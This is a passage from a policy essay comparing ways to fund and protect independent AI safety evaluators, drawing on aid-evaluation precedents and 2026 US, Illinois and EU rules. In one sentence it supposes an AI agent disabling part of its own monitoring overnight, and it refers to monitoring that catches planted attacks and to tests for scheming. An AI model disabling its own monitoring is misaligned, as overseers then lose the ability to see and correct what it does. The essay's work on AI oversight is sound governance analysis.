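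The premise about conditions is the weakest. The aid safeguards needed an authority above management that was willing to protect the evaluator, methods that other people could check, and enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Legislators could create the authority, but they can't legislate a reliable test for scheming. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet.

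Aid offices began evaluating before their methods were settled. The World Bank opened its evaluation unit in 1970, 21 years before the OECD's committee set out principles for evaluating aid. AI evaluators may have less time to develop their methods, but the precedent suggests they could start with what they can already check, such as whether a developer's monitoring works, and treat their wider conclusions about risk as expert opinion.

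Money and time could solve the shortage of evaluators. Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that this gives AI safety specialists about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will require.

### Where the two fields differ

Aid evaluators mostly judge finished work, so a later visit can show whether they were right. AI evaluators have to estimate the risk of something that hasn't happened. Suppose an evaluator gives each of ten models a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, when the true figure is 5 percent. The chance that none of the ten will cause one is about 60 percent, compared with about 90 percent if the evaluator were right. Ten releases without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the evaluator's estimates were accurate.

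An AI evaluator can still build a track record on smaller claims. For example, it could predict how often a company's monitoring system will catch a planted attack, and a second team could then plant attacks to test the prediction.

Who owns the evaluated body also matters. The governments on the World Bank's Board may want a flattering report, but they don't profit from a project as a developer's shareholders do from a model. If a new model would earn $500 million a month, an evaluator's recommendation to delay it for two months while engineers repair the monitoring would cost the company $1 billion. A bad rating for a water project embarrasses its manager and perhaps a minister, but rarely costs anyone so much. An AI evaluator may therefore face more pressure than an aid evaluator with the same formal protection, and the company's directors are less likely to shield it because they also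 want the profits.

AI also changes much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A complicated ICAI review takes about ten months, so an evaluator who began a review of that length in April would report on GPT-5.5 the following February. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by staying at the company permanently and examining things that outlast a single model, such as the company's monitoring and its rules for using models internally.

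When aid agencies keep evaluation findings secret, it is usually because the findings are embarrassing or because a government gave them information in confidence. A finding about an AI model may also contain instructions for a cyberattack, so the aid rule of publishing nearly everything needs an exception for such findings.

Finally, AI can harm people who never chose to use it. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may not be the developer's customers or even live in the same country. Villagers with a broken well can't vote out the donor's government either. In both fields, the people with most at stake have little control over the body being evaluated, so the need for evaluation is more similar than the other differences suggest. But a failed well usually harms only the people who were meant to use it, while a developer that spends little on evaluation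 saves money and leaves strangers with much of the extra risk. This is a good reason for governments to require AI evaluation and make developers pay for it.

### Four designs compared

The designs below are simplified, and a country could use several of them together.

| Test | Office inside the developer | Donation-funded non-profit | Government institute | Licensed evaluators on a levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
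| Money | The developer's board sets the budget and can cut it | Donors give the cash; the developer may give tokens | A legislature or ministry | Developers pay a levy at a rate fixed by law |
| Appointments | The board chooses the head | The non-profit's own board chooses its leaders | Ministers, unless a law says otherwise | Evaluators choose their staff; a public body assigns them to developers |
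| Access | Potentially the widest, from the start of training | What the contract allows, while it lasts | Mostly voluntary now; a law could compel it | A legal right |
| Publication | The board decides | Free, apart from redactions | Free in principle, but ministers may object | Compulsory, with a public body checking redactions |
| Duty to respond | Management answers to the board | None, unless the contract adds one | None now; a law could add one | In the law |
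| Exposure to capture | Colleagues, promotion and shares | Friendships, future access, jobs and donors' beliefs | Ministers' plans for the industry | Jobs at developers, and lobbying of the public body |

### An office that reports to the developer's board

This design applies the World Bank's model within a company, and American developers have recently promised something like it. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the main terms were that each company would adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether they worked, and set up a board committee to read the reports of both its internal and external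 auditors.

The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to have an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of the month, and minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first board committee meeting by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it.

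An internal office could watch a model from its first day of training and wouldn't have to negotiate a contract each time it wanted to see a file. If an AI agent disabled part of its own monitoring one night, an internal evaluator could read the logs the next morning, while an outside evaluator might not hear about it for weeks.

The office would report to directors who profit from the models. If it recommends a delay that would cost $1 billion, the directors may decide that the evidence isn't strong enough, and they control both the office's budget and whether its reports are published.

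A company could reduce the problem by requiring the office to go to a regulator when the board rejects a finding of serious danger. American securities law already places a similar duty on accountants. An accountant who finds a serious illegal act that the managers won't deal with must report it to the board, which then has one business day to inform the regulator. If the board doesn't, the accountant must give the regulator the report. The rule for AI would cover only the gravest cases, and milder findings could still go no further than the committee's minutes. Every large developer should have such an office because it can work quickly, but the public needs another evaluator too.

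### A non-profit with an access contract

METR already works this way, and it has published findings that the companies probably didn't enjoy reading.

Critics object that the companies decide how much such an evaluator can see. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition wanted audits to be mandatory as well as independent.

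A better contract would partly solve this problem. A developer could agree to give twelve months' notice before ending an evaluator's access, and to let the evaluator announce the notice on the day it arrives. If Anthropic gave notice in January after a harsh report, METR's staff would keep their access until the following January and could tell the public that the notice came after the report. An evaluator halfway through an assessment would also have time to finish it.

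A contract binds only the developers that sign it. If three of five developers invite an evaluator in and two refuse, the public learns most about the three that had least to fear from an inspection. The evaluator can name the companies that refused, which may embarrass them, but a company with plenty of customers might not care.

The non-profit design is still the best one available today. It needs no new law, and an organisation that answers to no minister can criticise both the government's tests and the companies'. Legislators who want something stronger should avoid destroying it in the process, as they would by making it illegal for a developer to share secrets with anyone except the official evaluator.

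### A government institute

A law can give an evaluator access that the developer can't withdraw. In the United States, the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, by the members of Congress Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would do this. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Those powers might matter if METR is right about how quickly Anthropic's progress has sped up.

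There is some evidence from other industries for using public evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues cite nine case studies of auditing regimes, in which public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the work where the risks were high and the information sensitive. Many AI evaluations involve both. The case studies also suggest that too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient.

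The best reason to worry about this design is that the government has its own interests. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was about to become director of the US center. Transformer relays a report that the Commerce Department changed its mind while Burns was already onboarding. It then reportedly chose Chris Fall, who used to run the Energy Department's Office of Science. A department that can drop a director so late can also choose one who won't cause trouble, though Burns's past employers might have been a sensible reason for caution and Fall may do the job well. At the IMF, by contrast, management has no power over who runs the evaluation office.

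A developer may also fear what officials will do with what they learn. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this amounted to an order to withdraw the model from the public. The government may have had good security reasons, but a company that has just lost its best product this way may tell its staff to answer the next government evaluator's questions as briefly as the law allows.

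Congress could meet much of this objection by separating the people who test models from the official who can block them. The institute's director would serve one fixed term, and the institute would send its findings to Congress and the Commerce Secretary at the same time. The Secretary would have to publicly explain any decision to block a model, or to allow the release of one the institute thought dangerous. The SAFE AI Act would leave the power to block models with the Secretary, but the center is part of the Secretary's department, so the separation would need extra rules like these.

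Separation wouldn't stop a president and Congress who both wanted the industry left alone from shrinking the institute, as British ministers shrank ICAI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how quickly opinion can shift. In 2023 OpenAI called for licences for powerful models, but later the federal government opposed states that tried to regulate them.

The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to start. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, the embedded evaluators might not start until July 2028.

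### Licensed evaluators and a levy

A levy is a compulsory charge on every company of a certain kind. Large AI developers would pay it into a fund, and a public body would use the fund to pay private evaluators. Developers would not choose who evaluates them or decide how much to pay.

In practice the system might work like this:

1. The tax authority collects the levy at a rate fixed by law, so nobody has to negotiate it with the companies.
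2. The public body licenses evaluators that can protect secrets, manage conflicts of interest and keep proper records.
3. For each developer, it removes any evaluator with a conflict and picks one of the others by lottery.
4. The evaluator works at the developer for two years, with a legal right to see whatever it needs.
5. A second licensed evaluator repeats a random sample of the tests.
6. The public body receives the full report, checks the redactions and publishes the rest. The developer has six weeks to answer each finding.

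Suppose there are three licensed evaluators, and a member of one team is discussing a job with the developer. The public body would either remove that person from the work or choose at random between the other two evaluators. The evaluator chosen would receive the same fee for a harsh report as for a mild one, and the developer couldn't refuse to renew the contract.

Legislators would have to decide what to tax. Revenue is easy to measure, but a company may train a dangerous model before it has earned anything. The computing power used to train and run models is more closely tied to the risk. Its price is easy to manipulate when a developer rents it from a company that owns part of the developer, so the tax should be based on the number of calculations rather than on what the developer spends.

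There should also be only one licensing body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could choose among regulators that relied on fees from the firms they supervised. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched in 2007 to a regulator that Congress abolished after the crisis. If two public bodies competed for developers' levies, each would have a reason to keep its evaluators lenient.

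A sceptic might reply that an evaluator needs the developer's trust more than a legal right. Nobody can order researchers to mention half-formed worries in casual conversation, and employees may say much less to a stranger assigned to their office by lottery. Aid evaluators had a similar problem when staff saw them as inspectors.

The objection is right that assigned evaluators would probably hear less gossip. But they could get logs and documents from companies that would never have invited METR, and that access matters more for the companies with the most to hide. A developer could also keep its voluntary evaluator, and any disagreement between the two would give the public information that neither evaluator could have provided alone.

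The lottery wouldn't solve the staff shortage. With only three evaluators, each would evaluate the same developers again every few years, and its employees would still want jobs with them. The rules on later employment would therefore have to apply from the start, along with grants to help new teams qualify.

### A budget for a $10 billion developer

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year. The aid offices' ratios give very different answers to how much its evaluation should cost.

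| Basis | Share | Annual budget for the developer's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank office, as a share of administrative spending | 0.91 percent | $91 million |
| IMF office, as a share of administrative spending | 0.5 percent | $50 million |
| ICAI before its cut, as a share of all UK aid | Under 0.03 percent | Under $3 million |

The IMF's ratio gives a budget about 18 times as large as ICAI's, mainly because the two ratios use different bases. The IMF's base is its administrative budget, which covers salaries, travel and offices but not the money the Fund lends. ICAI's base is UK aid, which includes everything the money buys, such as vaccines and wells.

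A developer's $10 billion includes both kinds of spending. Suppose $2 billion goes on staff and offices and $8 billion on computing. If only the $2 billion counts as administration, the IMF's ratio gives the evaluator $10 million. But the company uses computing to make the models that the evaluator has to examine, so it isn't much like a loan or a shipment of vaccines. More computing also means stronger models and more AI agents to watch. These are reasons to count at least some of it, though doubling the computing wouldn't double the cost of evaluation.

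A better method is to estimate what the work would cost. Suppose each evaluator costs $700,000 a year, including pay, security and support. ICAI's ratio would pay for four people and leave nothing for computing. Four people could probably complete one serious assessment at a time, since METR used the equivalent of about two and a half for its autumn study of Anthropic. They couldn't also test each new model, investigate incidents and check the monitoring. With $50 million, an evaluation body could employ 30 people for $21 million and have $29 million left for computing, repeat tests and outside specialists.

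The right budget for such a developer is therefore probably much closer to $50 million than to $3 million. But 30 people would be more than METR's entire technical staff, and a levy of 0.5 percent on five developers of this size would raise $250 million a year, more than the existing evaluators could spend well. Legislators could start at 0.1 percent, which would raise $50 million from the five companies together, and write later increases into the law so that the companies couldn't lobby against each one.

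### What legislators have chosen so far

Apart from the SAFE AI Act, most of the laws and bills match none of the four designs. They require an outside evaluator but let the developer choose and pay it, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors under the old system. They differ in how far they protect the evaluator afterwards.

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring independent audits of AI developers. California and New York don't require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, according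 to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The law does well on access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. According to a guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's attorney general and emergency management agency also get the report. METR has no such rights at any company.

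SB 315 is weaker on money and appointments. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the fee can't depend on the results. But because the audit is annual, a developer can respond to a harsh one by hiring a different auditor the next year.

The audit also mostly checks compliance. Suppose a developer's published framework promises to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge, using a test that became too easy for models a year ago. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test each time, just as the World Bank's project team could confirm that contractors had drilled 196 wells. The penalties are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year, $3 million is 0.03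 percent of spending.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a test of the models themselves. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it is meeting its compulsory duties under the EU's AI Act. The developer still chooses the evaluator. It can also go without one if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The exception for a failed search is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets a company that dislikes scrutiny benefit from the shortage.

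A draft bill in the US House was closer to the levy design. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have certified "independent verification organizations", and developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to hire one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes how these auditors would have judged whether a company's measures against risk were adequate and whether it followed its own framework. That would have fixed one of the faults in the Illinois law, but the bill would also have overridden state laws on developing frontier models.

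Two later bills, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, also rely on such organisations, and neither would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill has much weaker rules for evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a system in which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects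 auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Auditors in Gujarat competed in this way, and requiring them to register wouldn't have prevented it.

The draft does have one good rule that few developers' contracts contain. An evaluator that found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, whether or not the developer agreed. The rule would apply only in extreme cases, though. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold probably wouldn't have counted, because METR still rated the risk of catastrophe as low.

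Even after such a warning, the department couldn't block the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would give no special weight to the evaluator's opinion. A hearing before a judge would protect companies from a government that used its powers to punish them, and after June Anthropic has reason to want that protection. But the department would need to make a detailed case while the danger was imminent. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

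Illinois could get most of the benefits of the levy design by amending its law before the first audits. Each developer would pay the audit fee to the state instead of to the auditor, and a state agency would choose the auditor by lot from the firms that met the law's competence and independence tests. Even if only two firms qualified in 2028, the draw would stop a developer from replacing its auditor after a harsh report.
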